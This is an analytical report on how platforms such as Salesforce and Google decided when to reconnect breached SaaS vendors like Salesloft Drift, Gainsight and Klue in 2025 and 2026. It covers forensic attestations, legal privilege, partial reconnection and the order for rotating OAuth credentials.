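Under SIFMA's wording, the company attests "to the best of their knowledge", so an honest attestation can still be wrong. SIFMA also asks for evidence that key systems have returned to "pre-infection resilience". On its own, that is a poor standard, because those systems were weak enough to let the intruder in. The planned improvements therefore need as much attention as the repairs.

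The G7 group also asks for a detailed root cause in its main paper, which Gainsight could not have supplied. A vendor in this position can attest only to what it doesn't know and what it has assumed instead. Gainsight assumed that the tokens had leaked from its own systems, but it published that assumption only after Salesforce had restored the connection.

### Deciding before the forensic report exists

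SIFMA advises disconnected firms to consider deciding whether to reconnect without waiting for the forensic report, and adds that most firms don't think they need the report to decide. Its main reason is that the report takes longer to produce than the attestation and usually isn't ready during the assure phase. By then the client should also have had many conversations with the compromised company, and for some clients even the attestation is a formality.

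Waiting for a forensic report before reconnecting is worthwhile only if the report might change the decision. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 5% chance that an intruder remains, and that the full report would reveal a remaining intruder half the time. A theft would cost the customer $1 million, and each week without the integration costs $10,000. If a remaining intruder would strike before the report arrived, waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $25,000. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the report is due in two weeks, since the delay costs $20,000, but not if it is due in four weeks, since the delay then costs $40,000.

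These numbers are invented, and real customers would differ widely. A customer whose support cases are full of passwords has more to lose from a theft. Waiting does less harm if the customer has a good substitute for the integration. According to the G7 group's main paper, a workable contingency plan reduces the pressure to hurry the checks. Salesloft's users could import contacts from spreadsheet files while Salesforce was disconnected, and a sales team that could tolerate this for a month had time to ask more questions.

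SIFMA also has the client's security department estimate the remaining risk and the business department that relies on the connection decide whether to accept it. Security may disconnect a vendor on its own in an emergency, but it would not normally decide whether to reconnect. This is reasonable because the business department knows what the outage costs, but that department is also most directly affected by the outage and may give too little weight to a theft that hasn't happened.

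Salesforce's treatment of Salesloft shows how a client can act on partial findings. On Saturday 6 September 2025, Salesloft reported in an interim update that Mandiant had verified the segmentation between Drift and Salesloft's main product. The next day, Salesloft announced that the main product was connected to Salesforce again, while Salesforce kept Drift disabled, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Mandiant continued its work for another 24 days, but it had already determined whether an intruder in Drift could reach the main product, which was the finding needed to reconnect that product. Drift needed more evidence because the intruder had been inside it.

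Some financial institutions don't allow this flexibility. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) owns three clearing agencies, which process and settle American securities trades. In 2025 the agencies proposed requiring a disconnected participant to supply a detailed and auditable report from an outside cybersecurity firm before it could reconnect (SEC, 2025). The SEC, the American securities regulator, approved the rules that November. PolicyRisk's *SEC Greenlights Fixes for Wall Street System Glitches and Outages* (2025) lists the report's required contents, including a timeline, a root cause analysis and confirmation of at least 72 hours of normal operation.

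SIFMA's position changed with its members' role. In its framework they are mostly clients deciding whether to trust a compromised supplier, whereas under the clearing agencies' rules they would be the ones disconnected. SIFMA objected to parts of the proposal, and the agencies then agreed to accept a summary of the outside firm's report instead of the full report.

### Who signs

SIFMA prefers that an individual accountable for security within the compromised company sign the attestation. This person should be senior, well known to the disconnected firms, and technically able to discuss everything in the attestation. For some incidents, the outside firm that investigated can sign instead.

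The annex's stated outcome for the assure phase mentions only the accountable individual, and its answer on who may sign omits SIFMA's sentence about empowering an outside firm. Outside firms aren't banned from signing, though. Under the annex, they are still expected to be able to produce "detailed attestations", and the G7 group's main paper says that many larger clients may require an attestation from a reputable security company. A vendor with large customers should therefore expect some of them to reject a signature from its own officer.

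The two signatories, the vendor's security chief and the investigator, know different things. The security chief knows which credentials the company holds, which repairs are unfinished and what it will spend on security next year, and will still be there to answer for any promises. The investigator knows what the logs and machines contained and has less reason to present the findings favorably, but cannot promise anything about the period after the contract ends.

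According to PolicyRisk, the clearing agencies require a participant to supply the outside firm's report or a summary, an attestation from one of the participant's own officers, and an indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain losses. All three are a heavy burden for a small software company, but the first two would suit any platform. The investigator would sign the findings, and the officer would sign the list of completed and unfinished work.

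### How the published summaries are worded

The four public investigation summaries from the main cases are all on the vendors' own websites. Clari/Salesloft published a summary of Mandiant's work on Drift. Gainsight published one on Mandiant's work on its main product and another on CrowdStrike's work on five other products. Klue published CrowdStrike's findings in a post by its chief executive, Jason Smith. None of the summaries has an investigator's signature or is an attestation in SIFMA's sense, although the vendors may have given platforms signed statements privately.

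The most important distinction in these documents is between what the investigator verified and what it did not find. To verify that two systems are separate, the investigator has to examine the connections between them. A statement that it found no intruder is only as reliable as the search and the records behind it.

| Investigation | Scope | End date | Verified | Not found | Missing from the summary |
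|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant on Drift | Root cause and extent; containment; separation from Salesloft's main product | 30 September 2025 | Repairs; separation of the two products | Continuing compromise of Drift; compromise of Salesloft's devices, production cloud systems or email | Origin of the GitHub tokens; number of customers affected; period covered by the logs |
| Mandiant on Gainsight | Root cause and extent; containment | 5 December 2025 | Repairs, including new credentials for S3, Snowflake and Salesforce | An active intruder in Gainsight's logs | Any root cause; number of customers affected; period covered by the logs |
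| CrowdStrike on Gainsight | Five other Gainsight products | 4 December 2025 | Separate cloud and code systems; read-only limits on the one link; repairs | Connections from known addresses; signs of unauthorised access in cloud logs | Period covered by the logs |
| CrowdStrike on Klue | All of Klue's systems, according to Klue | 30 June 2026 | No repairs mentioned | Access beyond the integration service; origin of the GitHub token | Whether CrowdStrike checked the repairs; number of customers affected; period covered by the logs |

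Klue's entry in the "verified" column is the surprising one, because Klue's long list of improvements appears under the title "CrowdStrike Investigation Summary". Klue presents the improvements as its own work and nowhere states that CrowdStrike verified them. CrowdStrike may well have done so, but a customer deciding whether to reconnect would need to ask.

The Drift summary could mislead readers in a similar way. One heading states that a search of Salesloft's environment found no evidence of attacker activity, and the list of searched areas beneath it includes Salesloft's production application systems. Two sentences later, the summary reports that Mandiant found nothing "beyond limited reconnaissance" related to the Salesloft application environment. Reconnaissance is attacker activity, so the heading is too broad. The list also omits Salesloft's GitHub account, where the intruder had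 spent months.

At Gainsight, Mandiant set out to determine the root cause, but the summary doesn't mention whether it succeeded. Customers learned from Parameswaran's later post that it had not, and that the logs covered only one year. The summary lists the verified repairs as instructions, such as "Delete Unused Access Keys" and "Evaluate and implement scanning solution for sensitive credentials", so a reader can't tell how much of each task was complete on 5 December.

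Gainsight restated some claims in stronger terms. CrowdStrike's review of the cloud logs found no activity consistent with unauthorised access. Further down the same page, Gainsight wrote that the investigation had confirmed that the five products "were not compromised". The evidence was good, especially on the separation of the systems, but a search of logs cannot confirm that there was no compromise. After Salesforce lifted its block, Gainsight's chief executive, Ganapathi, described the company's repairs in *Salesforce Re-Enables Gainsight Connections* as "independently validated" by both firms. That was a fair description of the repairs, but it did not cover how the tokens had leaked, which was still unknown.

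Some of the dates are also inconsistent. In CrowdStrike's summary, Salesforce alerted Gainsight on 21 November, a day after Gainsight hired Mandiant to investigate. Parameswaran dates the alert to 19 November, which makes more sense. Salesloft has given both 26 and 28 August as the date it engaged Mandiant. Neither mistake changes the findings, but both suggest that nobody compared the documents closely before publication, and a client should ask for one agreed timeline.

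### An investigator whom the vendor pays

In all four investigations, the vendor paid the investigator and published only a one- or two-page summary. A platform or customer could reasonably ask why it should rely on the result.

One reason for clients to trust a clean finding is that the investigator's reputation would suffer if a second theft followed. SIFMA recommends that suppliers keep a second investigator available, in case clients lose confidence in the first.

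An investigator's concern for its reputation is a weaker safeguard when its statement is cautiously worded. If an intruder reappears at Gainsight, Mandiant's statement that it found no evidence of one in the logs will still be true. An investigator may also hope for more work from the vendor. CrowdStrike's continuing work for Klue gives it a reason to catch the next intruder quickly, but also to stay on good terms with Klue.

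The vendors' second answer is that they did not restrict the investigation. Gainsight and Klue both wrote the identical sentence, "There were no constraints on their scope." This is reassuring because a vendor could otherwise steer an investigator away from an embarrassing server. But in both cases the assurance comes from the vendor, and the investigator is the one who would know. Even an investigator with unlimited access can't recover logs that no longer exist. Gainsight used two firms, but their work was not fully independent because CrowdStrike searched for indicators supplied by the investigation of the main product.

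Letting clients ask questions is the best of the three answers because it can supply what a summary leaves out. A client can ask which logs the investigator read, how far back those logs went, which systems the investigator didn't examine and which repairs it tested. According to SIFMA, many disconnected firms insist on a live conversation with the compromised company before they decide whether to reconnect, and treat industry-wide calls as only a starting point.

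How much a client can learn this way depends on its size. Gainsight gave both summaries to Salesforce first and told customers it would publish them after the two companies had discussed the findings. It later shared what Krempges called "the independent Mandiant report" with HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk, which may mean the published summary or something fuller. Ordinary customers could attend open video sessions. The last session announced before the reconnection was held on 5 December, the day Mandiant finished. Gainsight didn't give customers the conclusions until 8 December, so they had to question the company's leaders without them.

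A customer can rely partly on the platform's questions, but the customer and the platform face some different risks. Salesforce has to decide whether a vendor is safe enough for its whole platform, and it doesn't know which customers keep passwords in their support cases. Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had doubts about the Drift investigation. He told CyberScoop in September 2025 that he thought Salesloft was "still holding some stuff back".

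### How legal privilege discourages disclosure

A vendor may withhold information because lawsuits often follow a data theft. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but a company can usually withhold confidential communications with its lawyers and documents it prepared because of the litigation. Many companies therefore have their law firm hire the investigator after a breach, so they can argue that the forensic report is part of their legal defence.

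Capital One, an American bank, tried this after a 2019 theft exposed the data of about 100 million people in the United States. Customers sued, and in May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report. A district judge upheld the order that June.

Capital One's law firm had commissioned the report, but the bank had a contract with Mandiant for the same kind of work before the theft. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The court was not persuaded that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of a lawsuit.

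This conflicts directly with the advice on reconnection. SIFMA recommends that suppliers keep an investigator on retainer before any incident, write the needs of disconnected clients into the retainer contract, and send those clients the forensic report. A supplier that did all this would give future plaintiffs many of the arguments that succeeded against Capital One. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a cautious lawyer will plan for it, most simply by keeping the report short or giving it to very few people.

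The G7 group acknowledges that legal constraints can make transparency difficult, but it doesn't explain how to resolve the conflict. An attestation helps because it can describe the vendor's present condition without a full account of its past mistakes. The clearing agencies decided to accept a summary out of a related concern that a full report might contain confidential information that could move a company's share price. The four published summaries don't show whether lawyers shaped them, so a missing detail may reflect legal advice, a gap in the evidence or brevity.

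### The card industry's accredited investigators

The payment card industry gives the compromised company less control. The major card networks founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for anyone who handles card data and accredits forensic investigators. When a shop or payment processor loses card numbers, the networks can require it to hire an investigator from the council's list.

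The company still pays the investigator, so this arrangement doesn't remove the conflict of interest. But the investigator has to meet the council's independence rules and use its report template. The findings also go to the card networks and the company's bank. The networks can compare reports, and the company can't substitute a page of its own for the full document.

A company can comply with this and still protect its legal position by running two investigations. Target, an American retailer, did so after thieves took card data from its shops in 2013. One team from Verizon investigated for the card networks, and another worked for Target's lawyers. In 2015 a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the second team's work. The networks still received the facts they needed, but Target had to pay for two teams.

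A software platform could copy much of this, because a vendor cannot reconnect without the platform's consent. It could publish a list of acceptable investigators and a standard form for their findings, and insist on receiving the report directly. Google asked for less in November 2025, when it requested a security assessment under a scheme called CASA before restoring Gainsight's access, according to Krempges. CASA gives platforms a common standard for comparing the security of vendors' applications, but it does not investigate how an earlier theft happened.

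## Which connections a platform restores, in what order and on what conditions

A platform can restore some of a vendor's connections while keeping others blocked. In September 2025 Salesforce reconnected Salesloft's main product but kept Drift disconnected. In November 2026 it let another vendor's software run inside customers' Salesforce environments four days before it let that vendor's own servers connect. A partial return gives customers some of their tools back sooner, but it is safe only if an intruder in the blocked part can't reach the restored part.

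### Where a platform can divide a vendor

A vendor's connections are easiest to separate by product. Salesloft's main product and Drift connected to Salesforce as different apps, so Salesforce could restore one without the other.

A platform can also treat vendor software that runs on the platform's servers separately from connections that let the vendor's servers in. On Salesforce, the software is a managed package, which a customer installs in its own Salesforce environment. The connection is a connected app, and a thief with stolen tokens comes in through it rather than through the package.

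On 13 November 2026 Salesforce announced that it had disabled both the packages and the connected apps of ComplianceQuest, which makes quality-management software, after noticing suspicious use of the vendor's access tokens. It re-enabled the packages the next day but kept the connected apps off until 18 November. Customers therefore regained whatever ran inside Salesforce while the investigation continued. A package still carries some risk because its code can send data out, but an intruder would first have to alter that code.

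Salesforce may also have restored the packages before the connected apps for GoFundMe Pro, a fundraising service for nonprofits. An intruder used the service's programming interface in October and November 2026 and obtained credentials for its Salesforce connection, according to Infobae's *GoFundMe confirmó que un atacante accedió a datos personales de donantes* (2026). Salesforce's first notice covered both the connected app and the packages. By 24 November, Salesforce described only the connected apps as still disabled, in a statement quoted in WFTV's *GoFundMe alerts donors of data breach* (2026).

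Google blocked Gainsight less selectively, disabling the OAuth clients (applications registered with Google) whose return addresses were on domains such as gainsightcloud.com. These included the client that let people sign in to Gainsight with a Google account, so some customers could not log in at all. Gainsight offered to move them to SAML, another sign-in standard.

In each case the platform used divisions it could see from outside, such as app registrations and web addresses. It cannot see whether two of the vendor's products share a database or an administrator's password, so someone with access to the vendor's systems has to check.

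### Why segmentation can settle the question early

A platform can reconnect one product while another is still under investigation if the two are well separated. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance an intruder is still inside Drift. If nothing separates Drift from the main product, reconnecting the main product carries the same 20% risk. If an intruder in Drift would reach the main product only one time in fifty, the risk from that source falls to 0.4%, even with no new information about Drift.

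Investigators can also confirm segmentation more easily than most other facts about a theft. They can examine the current systems and trace every route between them, including network connections, shared cloud accounts, passwords that work in both places and staff who can administer both. They need old logs to find out how an intruder got in, and those logs may not exist.

The finding has a limit, because a barrier the vendor built in September would not have stopped an intruder who crossed in June. A platform should therefore ask whether the two sides were separated throughout the intrusion, and whether anyone has searched the supposedly clean side for signs that the intruder reached it.

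### Salesloft returns without Drift

Salesforce disabled Drift's connection at 04:09 UTC on 28 August 2025, eight days after the first mass revocation. It also disconnected Drift from Slack and Pardot, which it also owns. At 19:16 the same day, Salesforce announced that it had disabled every Salesloft integration.

Salesloft's support staff may have had no warning. Forty-three minutes after Salesforce's announcement, they were investigating reports of disconnections and sync errors, according to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). About three hours after the announcement, Salesloft told customers the reason for these problems and said it had no indication that its main product was compromised or at risk.

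Despite that statement, Salesforce kept the main product disconnected until Mandiant had verified the segmentation between the two products and checked Salesloft's repairs. On 7 September, just under ten days after the block, it re-enabled the Salesloft integrations "with the exception of any Drift app", citing steps that Mandiant had independently validated.

This was a reasonable decision, though the separation between the two products was incomplete. Mandiant verified that their applications and infrastructure were separate, but the intruder had also been in Salesloft's GitHub account, and a password copied from the code there could have given access to the main product without going through Drift. Salesloft had changed the credentials in the main product's environment and searched it for signs of the intruder, which addresses this risk better than Mandiant's finding does.

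Salesloft contacted each customer to reconcile their data before turning synchronisation back on, so not all customers got their connection back on 7 September. Salesloft did not close its own incident notice until 29 October.

### Whether Drift ever went back to Salesforce

Salesloft took Drift offline at 6 a.m. Eastern time on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. Each platform still had to decide for itself whether to accept connections from Drift. Clari/Salesloft reported that many outside integrations were online again and that others would follow, but did not name Salesforce among them.

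Drift probably never returned to Salesforce. In its last published statement about Drift, on 7 September 2025, Salesforce said the app would stay disabled until further notice. It closed the notice on 17 June 2026 without mentioning readmission. Salesforce had posted its advisory on Klue about two and a half hours earlier, so the closure may have been routine cleanup.

In March 2026 Clari + Salesloft, as the company was called after a merger, announced the "gradual sunset" of Drift and began referring its customers to another supplier, 1mind. The company presented this as a move to more advanced AI and did not mention the theft. The continued block may have contributed to the decision, because a chat agent is hard to sell if it can't pass its conversations to the customer's main sales database.

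### Gainsight's return, product by product

Gainsight had more products and platforms to reconnect. The dates below come mainly from Krempges and from Pingoru's *Salesforce Connection Restoration* (2025), a copy of Gainsight's status page with exact times. They are in UTC, so the first revocation falls on 20 November, which was still 19 November in the United States. The table lists 20 November for Salesforce on the assumption that all the products lost access that day. Help Net Security's *Salesforce investigates new incident echoing Salesloft Drift compromise* (2025) quotes Salesforce as saying it revoked the tokens for every application Gainsight had published on its platform.

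| Gainsight product | Platform | Cut off | Allowed back | Days offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer Success (the main product) | Salesforce | 20 November | 10 December | 20 |
| Skilljar | Salesforce | 20 November | 11 December | 21 |
| Staircase | Slack | Not published | By 16 December | Unknown |
| Customer Success | Slack | Not published | 18 December | Unknown |
| Customer Success | HubSpot | 20 November | 18 December | 28 |
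| Customer Success | Gong | By 24 November | 19 December | At least 25 |
| Staircase | Salesforce | 20 November | By 22 December | Up to 32 |
| Customer Success | Zendesk | By 21 November | 25 December | About 34 |
| Customer Communities, Northpass | Salesforce | 20 November | 27 December | 37 |
| PX | Salesforce | 20–26 November | 27 December | 31–37 |

Some of these dates need qualification. On 11 December, Skilljar's customers received instructions for reconnecting, but Salesforce did not approve Skilljar's new package until 27 December. The range for PX, which tracks how people use a product, reflects uncertainty about when it lost access. Pingoru's *Temporary Disconnection of Gainsight PX Salesforce Connection* (2025) shows that Gainsight first reported the loss on 26 November. HubSpot's date is the day it removed Gainsight's app from its marketplace. Gainsight warned that the removal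 might also affect existing connections.

Surprisingly, the compromised product, whose tokens the intruder had used, came back first, about 17 days before PX. If CrowdStrike's evidence that the other five products were separate had determined the order, those five would have returned first, as Salesloft's main product returned before Drift.

Timing partly explains this. The two investigations ended on 4 and 5 December, so by the time Salesforce had independent evidence that Staircase was separate, it also had the findings on the main product. Gainsight had called Staircase's infrastructure "completely isolated" on 24 November, but Salesforce did not reconnect Staircase on the basis of that claim.

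After 5 December, the order depended on other factors. Salesforce had to approve new packages for several products, and both companies had an obvious reason to start with the product most customers relied on. Segmentation evidence can bring a product back early only if the evidence arrives early and the product is otherwise ready to connect.

### Each platform made its own decision

HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk had paused their Gainsight connections independently, and Gainsight told customers in November that each would decide for itself when to resume. On 5 December it said it expected them to return after Salesforce. They did, between eight and fifteen days later.

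HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk may have relied on Salesforce's judgement, but they also received the evidence later. In a mid-December post, Krempges was still writing about sharing the Mandiant report with them. HubSpot and Gong approved their connections within about three days of that post, while Zendesk took nine. A vendor that wants all its connections back should therefore send the same documents to every platform on the same day.

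When Zendesk restored the connection, it accepted only the newer version of Gainsight's connector, so a small group of customers on the old version had to migrate first. The Gainsight panel that agents saw inside Zendesk was still unavailable at that point.

Salesforce owns Slack, but Gainsight's Slack apps returned up to eight days after the main Salesforce connection. Approval for one of the company's services did not immediately extend to the other.

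### Google's three conditions

Google's terms for restoring Gainsight's OAuth clients were unusually specific. According to Krempges, Google wanted Gainsight to:

1. revoke its OAuth tokens
2. change every OAuth client secret
3. complete a CASA Tier 3 assessment.

The App Defense Alliance, an industry group that Google helped to found, runs the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA). It took the requirements from a public checklist by OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. They cover, among other things, how an application checks logins, stores secrets and encrypts data. Google normally asks for an assessment when an outside application requests access to its most sensitive data, such as the contents of a Gmail account, and expects the developer to repeat it every year.

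At Tier 2, a developer can scan its own application and send the results to an approved laboratory. At Tier 3, the laboratory does the testing, and it also examines the servers the application runs on and where the application stores users' data.

Revoking tokens and changing secrets makes the stolen credentials useless. The assessment is a search for weaknesses that another intruder might exploit. None of the three conditions requires evidence that the previous intruder has gone, so a laboratory could pass an application while someone still had access to a developer's account. Salesforce covers that gap better by relying on forensic firms. The advantage of Google's list is that vendors know what to do and outsiders can tell whether they have done it.

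It is unclear how strictly Google applied the list. Krempges described the conditions on 26 November, and on 1 December Gainsight told users how to authorise its Google Calendar connection again. A Tier 3 assessment normally takes weeks, so either Google had never blocked the calendar client or it let the client return before the assessment was complete. Gainsight's updates give no date for a full return.

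### New packages as a condition of return

Salesforce let Gainsight's connections resume on 10 December, before it had finished the security review of the accompanying new package. Customers who installed the package saw a warning until it passed the review, which it had done by 12 December.

For the main product, the new package was recommended but optional. A customer that could not install it quickly could instead give the user who authorised the connection a permission called "Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps". That permission also lets the user approve other apps that the organisation has never installed, so an administrator who grants it should remove it once Gainsight is reconnected. For PX, Gainsight told customers that they had to install the new package before reconnecting.

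Gainsight stopped supporting its older package for displaying its screens inside Salesforce after 13 February 2026. It also warned Staircase customers who had just reconnected through the old connector that Salesforce was likely to disable that connector within weeks, so some of them faced having to reconnect again.

A replacement package lets the platform apply its current rules to software it approved years ago, but it does nothing about an intruder on the vendor's servers. A replacement is also not always a response to a theft. Salesloft (2026), for example, required all its Salesforce customers to move to a new package by 2 September 2026 because Salesforce was retiring connected apps across its platform in favour of a newer type.

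After the integration returned, Salesforce also limited how long Gainsight's connections lasted, apparently without telling Gainsight. In January 2026 Gainsight found from its logs that its Salesforce connections expired 30 days after a customer authorised them, regardless of use. Customers who had reconnected in December began to lose the connection again.

Gainsight objected that its connector already used refresh token rotation, which replaces the refresh token at each use so that a stolen copy soon stops working. Salesforce dropped the limit after what Krempges called "extensive technical and executive-level discussions", and Gainsight announced the change on 26 January. The limit had some merit, since a customer who has to approve a connection every month can't forget that it exists, but customers can't prepare for a condition that the vendor has to discover from failed jobs.

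### Klue and the meaning of a closed notice

Salesforce's advisory on Klue has the status "Resolved" and an end date of 17 July 2026, but these do not appear to indicate a reinstatement. The record behind the page shows that Salesforce last edited the advisory within a second of creating it on 17 June, so the end date was already there when it announced the block, 13 days before CrowdStrike finished investigating. The end date is also 30 days after the advisory's start date, which suggests a standard period for displaying notices.

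Salesforce's later advisories fit this reading. It restored Talent Rover, a recruitment product, on 11 November 2026, but the advisory for it had an end date of 17 November. It restored ComplianceQuest's connected apps on 18 November, a week before the end date on the ComplianceQuest notice.

Salesforce posted an explicit update when it readmitted Salesloft, Talent Rover and ComplianceQuest, but it never added one to the Klue advisory. No public statement from Salesforce confirms that it restored Klue's connection, though it may have done so without an announcement. A customer can find out by asking Klue or trying to connect.

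Vendors' own notices can also be a misleading guide to how long an outage lasted. Gainsight kept its Salesforce incident open for 118 days, although customers could reconnect the main product after 20. Salesloft kept its incident open for 62 days, although its integration was blocked for only 10. Measuring the outages by these closing dates would overstate both about sixfold.

### How much discretion the platform has

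The table compares Salesforce's decisions across the vendors. For Gainsight, the reason is the one Ganapathi gave. The others are Salesforce's own.

| Integration | Block announced | Return announced | Time off | Stated basis for the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft's main product | 28 August 2025 | 7 September 2025 | 10 days | Repairs validated by Mandiant |
| Drift | 28 August 2025 | None | – | – |
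| Gainsight's main product | 20 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 20 days | Repairs validated by Mandiant and CrowdStrike |
| Klue | 17 June 2026 | None | – | – |
| Talent Rover | 10 November 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 19 hours | Repairs by its owner, Bullhorn |
| GoFundMe Pro connected apps | 11 November 2026 | None by 24 November | At least 13 days | – |
| ComplianceQuest packages | 13 November 2026 | 14 November 2026 | 19 hours | None given |
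| ComplianceQuest connected apps | 13 November 2026 | 18 November 2026 | 5 days | Repairs by ComplianceQuest |

The case for letting the platform decide is strongest when an app first needs to be blocked. Between 10 and 19 November 2026, Salesforce announced blocks on four vendors, the last of them RB2B, which identifies visitors to companies' websites. If Salesforce had left this to customers, each would have had to hear about the problem, find the app and block it before the thief reached its records. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, disconnected Drift itself as soon as it learned of the breach, according to its *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025). A small charity that uses GoFundMe Pro is unlikely to have anyone watching for such news, but a central block protects it on the same day as a company like Palo Alto Networks.

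The platform's advantage is weaker when it decides whether to restore an integration, because customers can no longer see what standard it is using. In November 2026 Salesforce wrote that integrations would stay off until the vendor had completed the necessary remediation and demonstrated that they could be safely restored. This condition is clearer than the "until further notice" it used for Drift and Klue, but a vendor still can't learn from it what to repair or what would count as a demonstration.

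Talent Rover returned after nineteen hours, which is far too short for an investigation like Mandiant's, and Salesforce did not mention an outside firm. Bullhorn may have had a small problem that was easy to find and fix, in which case a quick return was right. Customers cannot tell from the published notices whether that was the case or Salesforce applied a lower standard.

Salesforce also has conflicting commercial interests in how long a block lasts. It sells its own tools for sales outreach and website chat, so a long block on Salesloft or Drift could win it business, but it loses goodwill when customers' other products stop working. Nothing published suggests that competition influenced any of these decisions, and Salesforce readmitted Salesloft within ten days. Publishing its criteria for restoring connections would still protect Salesforce from the suspicion of favoring its own products.

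None of Salesforce's notices describes a way to appeal or a deadline for a decision. Gainsight got the 30-day limit removed through talks between executives, which a company with a few dozen customers might struggle to arrange. Even short rules would improve on this. Google stated its conditions for Gainsight in one sentence, and the American clearing agencies publish a list of the documents they require before reconnection. Salesforce could publish the minimum evidence it expects, including whether an outside firm must verify the repairs, and still keep its discretion over hard cases.

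### What a customer can still refuse

A customer can stay disconnected for as long as it likes, even after the platform approves the connection. Dynatrace, a software-monitoring company, had disabled Drift in its own environment during the incident, and it could leave its connection off even after Salesloft notified it on 7 September that the connections were working again.

A customer can also accept only part of what the platform has restored. Gainsight used one package to display its screens inside Salesforce and another to exchange data, so an organisation could restore the screens and postpone the data connection. It could reconnect Gainsight to Salesforce and leave Zendesk disconnected. It could also limit Gainsight's connection to certain network addresses, as Gainsight advised.

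A Salesloft customer that declined the new package in 2026 would lose the connection in September because the vendor was retiring the old software. Customers also can't use the platform's controls when the platform fails. From 18 to 24 August 2026, a fault at Salesforce prevented some customers from opening the page where they manage connected apps.

Customers should check which parts of an integration return without their approval, because packages, unlike revoked data connections, can resume without a fresh authorisation. Gainsight's screens automatically reappeared inside Salesforce for every customer that had not removed the package, and ComplianceQuest's packages came back the same way. A customer that wants a package gone therefore has to uninstall it.

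In its November 2026 notices, Salesforce wrote that it had disabled the connected apps but did not mention revoking their tokens. If the tokens remained valid, an old connection could resume as soon as Salesforce lifted the block. A customer that has not yet decided to trust the vendor should look for active sessions and revoke them.

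## Issuing new credentials and grants

A vendor that a platform has readmitted needs new credentials of its own and a new grant from each customer, and it should obtain them in this order:

1. Secure the build pipeline and the token store, where the vendor keeps its customers' tokens.
2. Replace the client credentials and revoke any old tokens that still work.
3. Re-enable the application on the platform, or register a new one, with its new limits already in place.
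4. Let customers authorise it.

The vendor secures the token store first, because an intruder can take new tokens from an unsafe store as soon as they arrive. It replaces the client credentials next, because a thief who still has a working secret can use any refresh token stolen later. Customers authorise the application last, because they may have to do it again if the vendor changes the application's identity or limits after they have approved it.

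Salesloft followed almost the reverse order with Drift. Its first notice asked administrators to reauthorise Drift, but the Clari/Salesloft notices do not mention new client keys until 5 September. Salesloft later advised customers to treat every Drift integration as potentially compromised, which would include any API key they had created on its earlier advice.

### Why the token store comes first

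Replacing credentials may not stop an intruder who still has a way in, as happened with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. Its developers disclosed a first attack on 1 March 2026 and replaced their credentials. On 19 March the attacker returned and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy add-on to malicious code, according to Aqua Security's *trivy supply chain attack*. Any build script that fetched the add-on by one of those labels would have run the attacker's code.

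Aqua Security says the replacement was incomplete and left the attacker with credentials that still worked. The team revoked the old credentials over a few days rather than all at once, and Mondoo's *CVE 2026 33634* raises the possibility that the attacker used one that was still valid to steal the new ones. Nobody has shown that this happened. If it did, a complete list of the old credentials would not have been enough, because the attacker would have held some of the replacements too.

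Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* recommends that a team revoke all its credentials at once before issuing any replacements. This is disruptive for a product in daily use, since everything stops until the replacements are issued. A vendor can follow this advice more easily if a platform has already revoked its tokens, because its integration is down anyway.

Encrypting stored tokens does not protect them if an intruder can reach the program that decrypts them. In December 2022, an intruder stole customers' tokens and keys from CircleCI, which builds and tests software for other companies. CircleCI (2023) reported that all the stolen data was encrypted, but that the intruder had also extracted the encryption keys from a running process. At Klue, the intruder's code ran inside the integration service. Any integration has to decrypt its tokens to use them, so the vendor needs to control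 which people and programs can run code inside it.

### Replacing the client credentials

A new client secret stops a thief from using stolen refresh tokens, but it may leave those tokens valid. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, mentions as an advantage of ordinary OAuth that an application can change its credentials without invalidating its refresh tokens. This is convenient for routine maintenance, but after a theft, an intruder who obtained the new secret could use the stolen tokens again.

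Salesloft reported that changing Drift's client keys invalidated all the affected tokens. Some platforms may well work that way, but the standard does not require it, so a vendor should both change the secret and revoke the tokens.

The standard revocation method has limits for this purpose. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed it mainly for tidying up when a user logs out or removes an application, and wrote that it was not intended as a countermeasure to token theft. The vendor authenticates with its client credentials and sends the platform each token it wants to cancel, so it can't cancel a token if it no longer has a copy. Gainsight no longer held most of the stolen tokens, so it could not have cancelled those this way. Salesforce could cancel them because it had its own record of the tokens it had issued.

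A platform returns "success" whether it has just revoked the token or the token was already invalid. A vendor that sends 10,000 tokens for revocation and receives 10,000 successes therefore knows that none of them should work now, but not how many worked before.

The vendor can also use this step to replace its shared secret with a pair of keys, which the IETF recommends for identifying applications. The vendor signs with a private key, and the platform checks the signature with the matching public key, which a thief could not use to impersonate the vendor. The private key can be kept in a security module, a device or service that signs on request but does not release the key. An intruder on the vendor's servers could still request signatures from the module, but only while they had access.

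### The routes back and who has to act

A vendor has to decide whether to keep its application or register a new one, and whether to get consent once for each customer organisation or from each user. On some platforms, it can replace the tokens itself without getting new consent.

| Route | Who must act | What a thief could still reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Same application, new secret | The vendor, and customers if their tokens have gone | Old access tokens until they expire; unrevoked refresh tokens, if the thief gets the new secret |
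| New application identity | The vendor, the platform and every customer | The old tokens and secret, while the old application remains enabled |
| One authorisation by the integration user | One administrator at each customer | Individual users' old tokens, if nobody revoked them |
| Separate consent by every user | Every user at each customer | Any old token that the revocation missed |
| Replacement by vendor and platform | The vendor and the platform | Any new token issued before the store was secure |

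Registering a new application separates the integration more completely from its old tokens, which won't work with the new application even if a thief steals the new secret. However, every customer then has to authorise the new application, including any whose old grants had survived. Customers may also need to recreate their own settings for it, such as a rule that allowed the old application.

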